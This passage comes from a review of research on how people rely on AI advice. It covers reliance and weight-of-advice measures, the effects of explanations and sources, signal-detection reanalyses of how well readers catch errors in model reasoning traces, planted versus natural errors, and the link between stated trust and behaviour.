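A ratio of 1 means that people are as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. The ratio was about 1.05 for the group without highlights and 1.27 for the group with them, so the highlights may have helped people a little in telling right advice from wrong. The loan officer's ratio is 1.33. A person can have a high ratio and still get almost no benefit from the AI. For example, someone who accepts 4% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice has a ratio of 4 but rarely uses the AI's right advice.

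### Advice about quantities

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers measure how far they move with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 chickpeas, sees that the AI's estimate is 600 and settles on 550, they have given the advice a weight of 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight doesn't show whether the change made the estimate more accurate. One of the jars that Bo and colleagues photographed for their experiment held 403 chickpeas, so for that jar this person's error would have grown from 3 to 147.

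The formula can also give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant guessed 600, received advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped values this extreme from their analysis of weights.

To calculate RAIR and RSR from estimates, a researcher has to decide how far someone must move toward the advice before it counts as reliance. Bo and colleagues found that people relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials if any movement counted, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely. Among people who received ordinary advice, RSR was 0.15 with the loosest threshold and 0.68 with the strictest, so the same guesses can make people look easily led or fairly independent.

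### Too much reliance or too little

The loan officer relies on the AI too much by one standard and too little by another. The over-reliance rate of 80% suggests that the officer accepts far too much bad advice, and a manager might recommend more scepticism. But the officer was right 78 times, and would have been right 80 times by always copying the AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published research. People working with an AI often score higher than they do alone but lower than the AI does alone, which suggests that they should follow its advice more. Yet when researchers examine individual answers, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

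The contradiction arises because researchers judge reliance by how each case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance. They imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the AI then counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more likely to be right given what the person can know at the time.

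Guo and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right given that information, and always takes the better bet. They then define four quantities:

- The *reliance level* is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The loan officer followed it in 24 + 6 of the 40 disagreements, so the level is 30/40.
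- The *rational baseline* is the best score available from always following the same party. Here it is the AI's score of 80.
- The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI only as often as the real person did.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that a combination of human and AI can add. Guo and colleagues express a person's losses as fractions of it:

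reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

If the loan applications contain enough information to show who is right in every disagreement, the benchmark is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, as often as the officer did. The mis-reliant benchmark is therefore also 90, and reliance loss is 0. Discrimination loss is (90 − 78)/10 = 1.2, because the officer sometimes followed the AI for the wrong applicants. It is greater than 1 because the officer scored below the baseline.

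Following the AI in 30 of the 40 cases is best only for someone who can pick the right 30. This officer can't, and would gain two points by following the AI every time, so the officer's general willingness to follow it may still need adjustment. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

### What the ideal decision-maker could know

The result depends heavily on how much the loan applications reveal about who is right when the officer and the AI disagree. If they reveal nothing, the ideal decision-maker always follows the AI, because it is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The benchmark then equals the baseline of 80, and both formulas divide by zero. The best reliance level becomes 40/40, so the officer now under-relies, despite making the same decisions as before. If the benchmark is only slightly higher than the baseline,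 the formulas work, but a few misjudged cases can produce a very large loss.

Researchers seldom know how much the information reveals, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. For the upper estimate, they treat every case in the data as unique, which amounts to using hindsight to see who was right. This would give the loan officer a benchmark of 90. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases, work out whether the human or the AI does better in each group, and check the result on data they had set aside. The upper estimate is too high for loans, because repayment depends partly on events that can't be predicted from an application.

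Guo and colleagues also assume that people form their own view of each case, consult the AI, and then choose one of the two answers. Their method doesn't suit chickpea estimates, because people often settle on a number between their own estimate and the AI's. It requires a record of what people would have answered alone, which a one-stage experiment doesn't produce.

Guo and colleagues also assume that an explanation contains nothing beyond the case and the AI's recommendation, and conclude that it can't help the ideal decision-maker. This is plausible for a heatmap but less so for a language model's explanation, which may include a fact that wasn't in the question, such as the population of Brazil.

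### Old experiments, new scores

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. They used the upper estimate of the benchmark and confirmed their conclusions with the lower one.

Lai and Tan's experiment with heatmaps and hotel reviews was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline.

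Guo and colleagues also found a smaller discrimination loss when participants saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw heatmaps. This is a little odd, because overall accuracy is the same for every review and can't show which predictions to doubt. Participants may have weighed it against their own confidence in each case. But the baseline and the benchmark are so close that the calculation magnifies small differences.

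In the second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations had seemed to improve decisions in earlier studies, but the AI in those studies was much better than its users, so anything that made people more compliant would have had the same effect. With the equally accurate AI, people and AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

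Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance had cancelled out the benefits of the explanations. Guo and colleagues rescored the part of the experiment that used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should use explanations to help people distinguish the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and worry less about raising or lowering trust overall.

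In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's advice with the question, while others made a prediction before seeing it. The team found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people see when to rely on the AI. A two-stage experiment can therefore change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

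### What explanations do to reliance

More recent experiments have mostly supported Bansal and colleagues. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared advice alone with advice accompanied by feature highlights, examples, or both. None of the explanations reliably improved reliance among the 274 participants. People who saw examples relied more on wrong recommendations, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

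*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) shows how an explanation can improve a reliance score without improving people's judgment. In this experiment, written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations for different kinds of data. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the advice was right. If people become slightly more willing to accept all advice, their score will rise whenever they accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones.

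Kim and colleagues tested the kind of explanation people get from chatbots. They invented an AI called Theta and had ChatGPT write paragraphs supporting both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Some of Theta's responses included an explanation, some links to sources, and some both. Each participant saw eight responses, half of them wrong.

| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
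|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

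Whether sources or explanations lead to more correct answers depends on how accurate the system is. Theta was right half the time, and people who saw only sources answered correctly 52.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for those who saw only explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, explanations alone would have led to 72% correct answers and sources alone to 69%. The two would be equal at a system accuracy of about 75%. When a system is very accurate, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often is useful even if it doesn't help them find mistakes, although people who receive a wrong answer will be worse off.

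Bo and colleagues tested ways to make people treat explained advice more carefully. Each participant tried two difficult LSAT questions and then read advice from GPT-4o, which gave reasons for an answer that was right half the time. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the advice might need checking. Others saw highlights on words the model had been uncertain about, or saw only the reasons and had to work out the final answer from them.

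| Advice on LSAT questions | RAIR | RSR | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| With final answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer both reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to use less of the good advice, though that decrease wasn't statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and it did so on the LSAT (p = .04) but not when people estimated chickpeas and jellybeans. This is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks, and one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

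The RSR values in this table aren't directly comparable with those of Schemmer and colleagues. An LSAT question has five options, so a person and an AI can give different wrong answers, which can't happen in a task with only two options. If the person then keeps their own wrong answer, Bo and colleagues count it as correct self-reliance, because switching to the AI's answer wouldn't have helped.

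Overall, the LSAT participants resembled the loan officer. They were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after reading the AI's advice. The AI was right half the time, so they would have done better by copying it. Someone who picked the correct answer whenever either the participant or the AI had it would have been right 62.1% of the time.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations often fail to help. Fok and Weld argue that this is because an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier for people to verify.

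Their main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than searching for a path. The drawn path can help even when the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person can discard its mistakes and solve those mazes alone.

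Most explanations in research on AI advice aren't like this. An AI that classifies film reviews may highlight "special effects wowed me" and call the review positive. Those words are positive, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Highlights can also look wrong when the answer is right, and people may then reject good advice. Even if they accept it, they still have to work out the answer themselves. But a highlight works well for a question about where Albert Einstein was born, if it marks a sentence in a trustworthy source that says he was born in Ulm.

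Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In the five cases where they did, people working with the AI did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. The clean split is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verifiable after other researchers had published the results. A stronger test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

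Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A model might guess the answer to a geometry problem and then write a valid proof of it. A reader could use the proof to confirm the answer, even though it would reveal little about how the model works. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will do on other problems.

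Checking an explanation may also let a person confirm the AI's answer but not refute it. If the AI draws a path through a wall, the person knows that this path is wrong but not whether the maze has another one. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a single drawn path probably won't help much, because the person would also need to see the paths to the other two.

The results from Kim and colleagues partly fit this account. Sources let people check an answer, and people who had them agreed with fewer wrong answers. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click. Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate.

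Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, giving readers enough information to reject the answer. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the answers in these three cases 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

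## Error-detection experiments with AI reasoning

Detection judgments measure what readers notice more directly than reliance does, because people may submit an AI's answer despite spotting a contradiction in its explanation, or reject the answer without spotting anything wrong. Researchers know which items are wrong, so they can score every verdict. The simplest score is the percentage of correct verdicts, but it depends partly on how willing people are to accept answers in general.

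### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory gives researchers a way to measure sensitivity and response bias separately. Psychologists have long used it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that it suits any task in which people must tell two types of thing apart. When people judge AI answers, the two types are correct and incorrect answers, and two rates describe everything they do:

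- The *hit rate* (H) is the share of correct answers that people accept.
- The *false-alarm rate* (F) is the share of incorrect answers that people accept.

Suppose that every answer gives the reader some impression of being right. Correct answers give a stronger impression on average, but there is overlap, because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look convincing. The reader accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than a certain cut-off. If the impressions from each type of answer follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two peaks is the reader's sensitivity, called *d-prime*. The position of the cut-off is the response bias, *c*:

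d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with a d-prime of 0 accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

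The invented office workers who checked tax answers had a hit rate of 5/6 with or without explanations. Explanations lowered their false-alarm rate from 3/4 to 1/4, so d-prime rose from 0.29 to 1.64 and c moved from −0.82 to −0.15. The workers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less inclined to accept answers in general.

Accuracy mixes these two changes. Two hypothetical readers, Ana and Tom, both have a d-prime of 1. Ana has no bias, so she accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones. Tom is strongly biased towards acceptance (c = −1), so he accepts 93% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, Ana gets 69% of her verdicts right and Tom gets 62%. If only one answer in ten is wrong, Ana still gets 69% but Tom gets 87%. They are equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but which of them has the higher accuracy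 depends on how often the AI is right.

*Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, has the same problem. When half the answers are wrong, Ana's precision is 69% and Tom's is 57%.

The same formulas apply to advice-taking. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only when the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When there are two possible answers, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. When the AI disagreed with the invented loan officer's first answer, the officer accepted 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the incorrect advice, which gives a d-prime of 0.59.

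The formulas don't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common in short experiments, since a participant who sees four correct answers may well accept all four. The d-primes below are therefore calculated from all participants' pooled answers, which hides any differences between people.

### Accepting wrong answers

Besides collecting helpfulness ratings, Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied at random. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about these problems but probably couldn't solve most of them. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the eight correctly and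 half incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a small bonus for each judgment they got right.

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued that the answer was correct
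- a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 100% minus precision. They do not report d-prime or c, so the last two columns of this table are a recalculation from their acceptance rates:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | d-prime (recalculated) | c (recalculated) |
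|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The recalculation doesn't support this. People who saw the trace and people who saw the two-sided explanation had about the same d-prime, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the trace accepted many more correct answers but no more wrong ones. If the trace had merely persuaded them, they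 would have accepted more wrong answers too.

Palod and colleagues also state that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without one. That is probably true, but it implies that the other groups learned something from what they read.

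Their conclusion fits the one-sided explanation best, because people who saw it accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. But their acceptance of correct answers rose by more. The groups were small, so all these comparisons are tentative, and even the difference in d-prime between the trace and the answer alone could be due to chance.

The two-sided explanation may still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, because people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. Their c was almost the same as that of people who saw only the answer, so the explanation doesn't seem to have worked by making people more sceptical in general. Perhaps they noticed when the objections were weak. V3 had to write objections to every answer, including the correct ones. In the paper's example, R1 had evaluated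 an integral correctly, and V3's objections were mostly mistakes that somebody could have made, such as treating an even function as odd.

Participants seem to have relied heavily on whether a trace made sense to them. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's percentages imply that R1 was right in about 55% of the cases with a helpful trace and 44% of the others. Participants therefore treated a trace that seemed helpful as much stronger evidence of a correct answer than it was.

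Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's answer, so it can't show whether people would have judged the problems better without any AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) includes that comparison. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgment had less than half the odds of choosing the correct label compared with unassisted raters. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant for raters who saw only the judgment or other assistance without a judgment. An explanation may therefore help people evaluate an AI's wrong answer and still leave them less likely to be right than if they had never seen that answer.

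### Finding flawed steps

A model can also reach an acceptable conclusion through bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice. They showed 800 American crowd workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They had first checked the reasoning for errors, then planted a single error in some of the examples. The error was an *omission*, which removed a step that the verdict depended on; a *contradiction*, which reversed an earlier claim; or a *hallucination*, which added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

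Each participant judged only one item, so nobody could learn from earlier items what kind of error to expect. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and then whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

In this experiment a hit is a report of an error that is really there, and a false alarm is a report of an error in clean reasoning. The d-primes are again a recalculation:

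| Reasoning | Reported an error | d-prime (recalculated) | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, probably because there is no false sentence for the reader to point to. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common type of error in reasoning that six models had written themselves. But readers who accept an omission may not have made a mistake. Someone who says that a man was wrong to push into a queue because other people were waiting leaves out the premise that pushing in is unfair, and few listeners would call that an error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

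The results also depended on the verdict. For each scenario, Park and colleagues prepared one version with a verdict that matched the label in their dataset and another with the opposite verdict. Participants reported 55% of contradictions when the verdict matched and 82% when it didn't. False alarms on clean reasoning also rose, from 4% to 27%, and d-prime, which measures how well participants told contradictory reasoning from clean reasoning, fell from about 1.88 to 1.53. The opposite verdict mainly made participants more willing to report errors, whether or not there were any.

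Some of those false alarms may have been reasonable. A reader who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has good reason to suspect an error in the argument for it, even if two annotators found none.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding confident phrases such as "without doubt" or hedges such as "might". Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Tone had no reliable effect on trust, which averaged 2.70 for both confident and neutral reasoning and 2.56 for hedged reasoning. Park and colleagues conclude that people scrutinize reasoning less when its tone is confident.

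People reported errors less often when the reasoning had a confident tone, but this doesn't show by itself that they had become less able to find errors. They may only have become less willing to report them. The percentages also seem to include clean reasoning, since their average (about 46%) is close to the average for all four types of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed types (58%). Some of the reports that a confident tone prevented may therefore have been false alarms, though people probably did miss some real errors, because the drop was largest for omissions.

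The trust ratings are harder to interpret because participants always answered the question about errors first. Those who reported a planted error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. Finding an error is a good reason to trust a system less, but someone who has just written that the reasoning is flawed might also feel awkward about giving it a high rating. If Park and colleagues had asked half of the participants about trust first, they could have measured how much of the gap came from this wish to be consistent.

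Agreement with the verdict was also somewhat lower among people who reported errors. Park and colleagues say that their data don't show that people stop checking once they like the answer. The correlation could arise in several ways. For example, people who found an error might have changed their minds about the verdict.

### Pointing to the error

Park and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error but did not score whether they located it correctly. A participant who objected to a sound sentence therefore got credit for catching the planted error. Asking people to identify the faulty step, known as *error localization*, reduces the credit they get for suspecting an error without finding it.

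In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) used this task to compare six ways of presenting reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format, kept only those it got right in all six, and planted one error in some traces. The 50 participants, recruited through university classes, identified the faulty step or said there was no error. They later chose their favourite format.

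| Format | Chose it as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Identified the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

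Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats even though plain reasoning is easier to check. Their best example is the plan followed by a solution, which people liked most but in which they often failed to find the faulty step. A plan may look organized without making each calculation easier to verify.

The evidence for a general conflict between preference and performance is weaker. The plan beat plain reasoning by only 13 votes to 11. People also rated plain reasoning, the format that worked best, highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on it. They most often named the series of subproblems as the best format for locating errors, and they found 90.5% of the faulty steps in it. Lim and colleagues stress its high rate of false alarms, but the difference from plain reasoning is about five people out of 24 against two out of 26.

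The formats didn't contain the same mixture of errors. Lim and colleagues could plant errors in the factual problems only for the subproblem and template formats, because the other formats could not be edited cleanly. Some of the difference between formats may therefore come from the problems rather than the formats themselves.

### Knowing which steps mattered

Even if the answer and every step are correct, a reader may be wrong about how the model reached the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which sentences in a trace had influenced later ones. They used traces from two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, on simple maths problems. To identify the actual influences, they deleted an earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence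 again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

They then gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and asked which one had influenced the target; only one had. Participants also saw what the model wrote instead when that sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions.

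One question shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about how many metres James runs in a week, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to write about what it should find first. Deleting a more obvious choice, an earlier sentence restating that each sprint is 60 m, made no difference, presumably because the number was still in the problem.

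Someone who chose the restatement understood the maths but didn't know how this particular model would continue a text with one sentence missing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are bad at finding mistakes in reasoning. Its definition of influence is also narrow. If a fact appears twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, so neither would count as an influence even if the model needed the fact.

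The scores also differed a great deal between the two models, with participants choosing correctly on 37.8% of the questions about R1 and 20.9% of those about Qwen-3. A score below chance suggests that sensible-looking sentences drew people away from the correct one. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people shouldn't read these traces as a record of what the model used, but the exact score would probably change with other models and types of problem.

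Researchers can thus reach opposite verdicts on the same trace, depending on what they count as an error. An example is the model that writes that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, uses 13 cm in the next line and gets the right perimeter. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a participant should accept this answer because it is correct. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the participant should identify the 16 cm line as faulty. Levy and colleagues would ask whether that line affected anything the model wrote afterwards. Participants who score well on one of these tasks won't necessarily score well on another.

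### Planted and natural errors

The wrong answers in the exam experiment were R1's own mistakes, while Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues planted the errors in their experiments. Researchers who plant an error know exactly where it is and can compare two texts that are otherwise almost identical. But people may find planted errors easier or harder to catch than the errors models actually make.

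Planted errors could be easier to detect because they often clash with the sound reasoning around them, whereas a model may carry its own mistake through every later line and keep the text consistent. There is some evidence of a gap, but it comes from automated checks rather than people. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a system that withholds doubtful answers from a model that queries databases. Its rule-based checks caught every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks by an AI judge led the system to withhold 70–90% of the answers with other planted errors. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Even the results for planted errors overstate how well the system distinguished wrong answers from right ones, because it also withheld at least a third of the unaltered correct answers.

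Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug at least some of the time. People found these bugs harder to catch than the natural ones, but someone had already caught all the natural bugs, so the collection left out any that everyone had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem with an answer key that doesn't depend on somebody noticing the error, as Palod and colleagues did with their exam questions.

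The size of a planted error also affects how often people detect it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the scores. The experts caught 29% of the altered scores that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Planting only the larger errors could therefore have produced a detection rate almost twice as high as planting only the smaller ones.

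*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people who reviewed records of what an AI agent had done on a computer. They missed small but important errors in the usual long display of steps. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate. Measuring only confidence and response time would have made the interface look like a success.

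Experiments also differ from ordinary use in the length of the traces. The traces in Lim and colleagues' study averaged about four steps, while Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) designed the error-finding tool in *When the Chain Breaks* for traces with dozens of steps or even more than a hundred. People who can find an error in a four-step trace may not read far enough to find one in a trace that long.

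### How common the errors are

Experimenters usually include far more errors than people would meet in everyday use, because otherwise they would need a huge number of items to collect enough mistakes. This can make the results hard to interpret. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly, compared with 85.6% for students who saw the same steps in an interactive diagram. But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so someone who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, better than the average student with the best interface.

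Zhou and colleagues also asked students to identify the faulty step, which is better evidence that the diagram helped because students couldn't do this just by marking everything incorrect. Students located 85.2% of the errors with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text. The experiment still shows little about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. The statistics also contain a mistake, since the paper gives exactly the same test result for accuracy, localization and response time, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

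Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong because, if an AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything will do well whether or not they read the explanations. But as with Theta's explanations and sources, the ranking can depend on how accurate the system is. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and participants had kept the same acceptance rates, those who saw the reasoning trace would have judged 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 66% for those who saw the two-sided explanation. Participants who accepted every answer without reading anything would have judged 90% correctly.

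People's warnings are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a reader catches 69.0% of contradictions and raises false alarms on 15.5% of clean traces, as Park and colleagues' participants did. If half of the traces contain a contradiction, 82% of the traces the reader flags will contain one. If only one trace in 20 contains a contradiction, that figure falls to 19%, even though the reader is just as good at telling flawed traces from clean ones.

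People probably wouldn't keep the same detection rates, though. A reader may stop looking for problems after a hundred good answers, or may become reluctant to flag a suspicious step after repeatedly checking others and finding them sound. Participants in an experiment with eight items and four errors don't have time to develop these habits.

### The effect of asking

Park and colleagues argue that their quick yes-or-no question about errors captures spontaneous scrutiny under conditions like those of ordinary use. The question is less demanding than a request to review every sentence. But someone who uses a chatbot at work usually wants to finish a task, and nobody asks them whether its reasoning contains an error. Asking tells readers that there may be one, which could lead them to look back for it.

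Two studies suggest that people might catch more errors when asked to look for them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study, who weren't told to look for errors, agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time even when its explanation was contradictory. Park and colleagues' participants, who were asked to report contradictions, caught 69.0% of them. But the tasks were very different, and some of Kim and colleagues' participants may have noticed a contradiction and accepted the answer anyway, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

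The wording of the question may also matter. When Park and colleagues used AI models as checkers, the models found 31% of omissions when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when the request described the different types of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. A request that focused on omissions raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%, so d-prime was lower than with the list of error types. If people respond similarly, one researcher could find that readers miss most omissions and another that they catch most of them, only because the two asked different questions.

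A less obtrusive test would give people a different job, such as summarizing an AI's solution for a colleague, and count how many planted errors they correct, mention or pass on. This would underestimate how many errors people notice, since some would see an error and say nothing. A separate group could read the same texts and be asked directly to find errors. Comparing the two groups would show how often people act on errors unprompted, relative to how often they find them when asked.

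## Studies that measure both stated trust and behaviour

Designers often use trust ratings to predict how people will use a system. These predictions are accurate only if higher ratings go with more reliance, which researchers can check by measuring both in the same experiment. Psychologists began doing this with industrial automation, where the ratings at first seemed to predict behaviour well.

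### Operators in a simulated milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Operators could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust in the automation. Trust and use had a high positive correlation, and operators took over from automation they distrusted.

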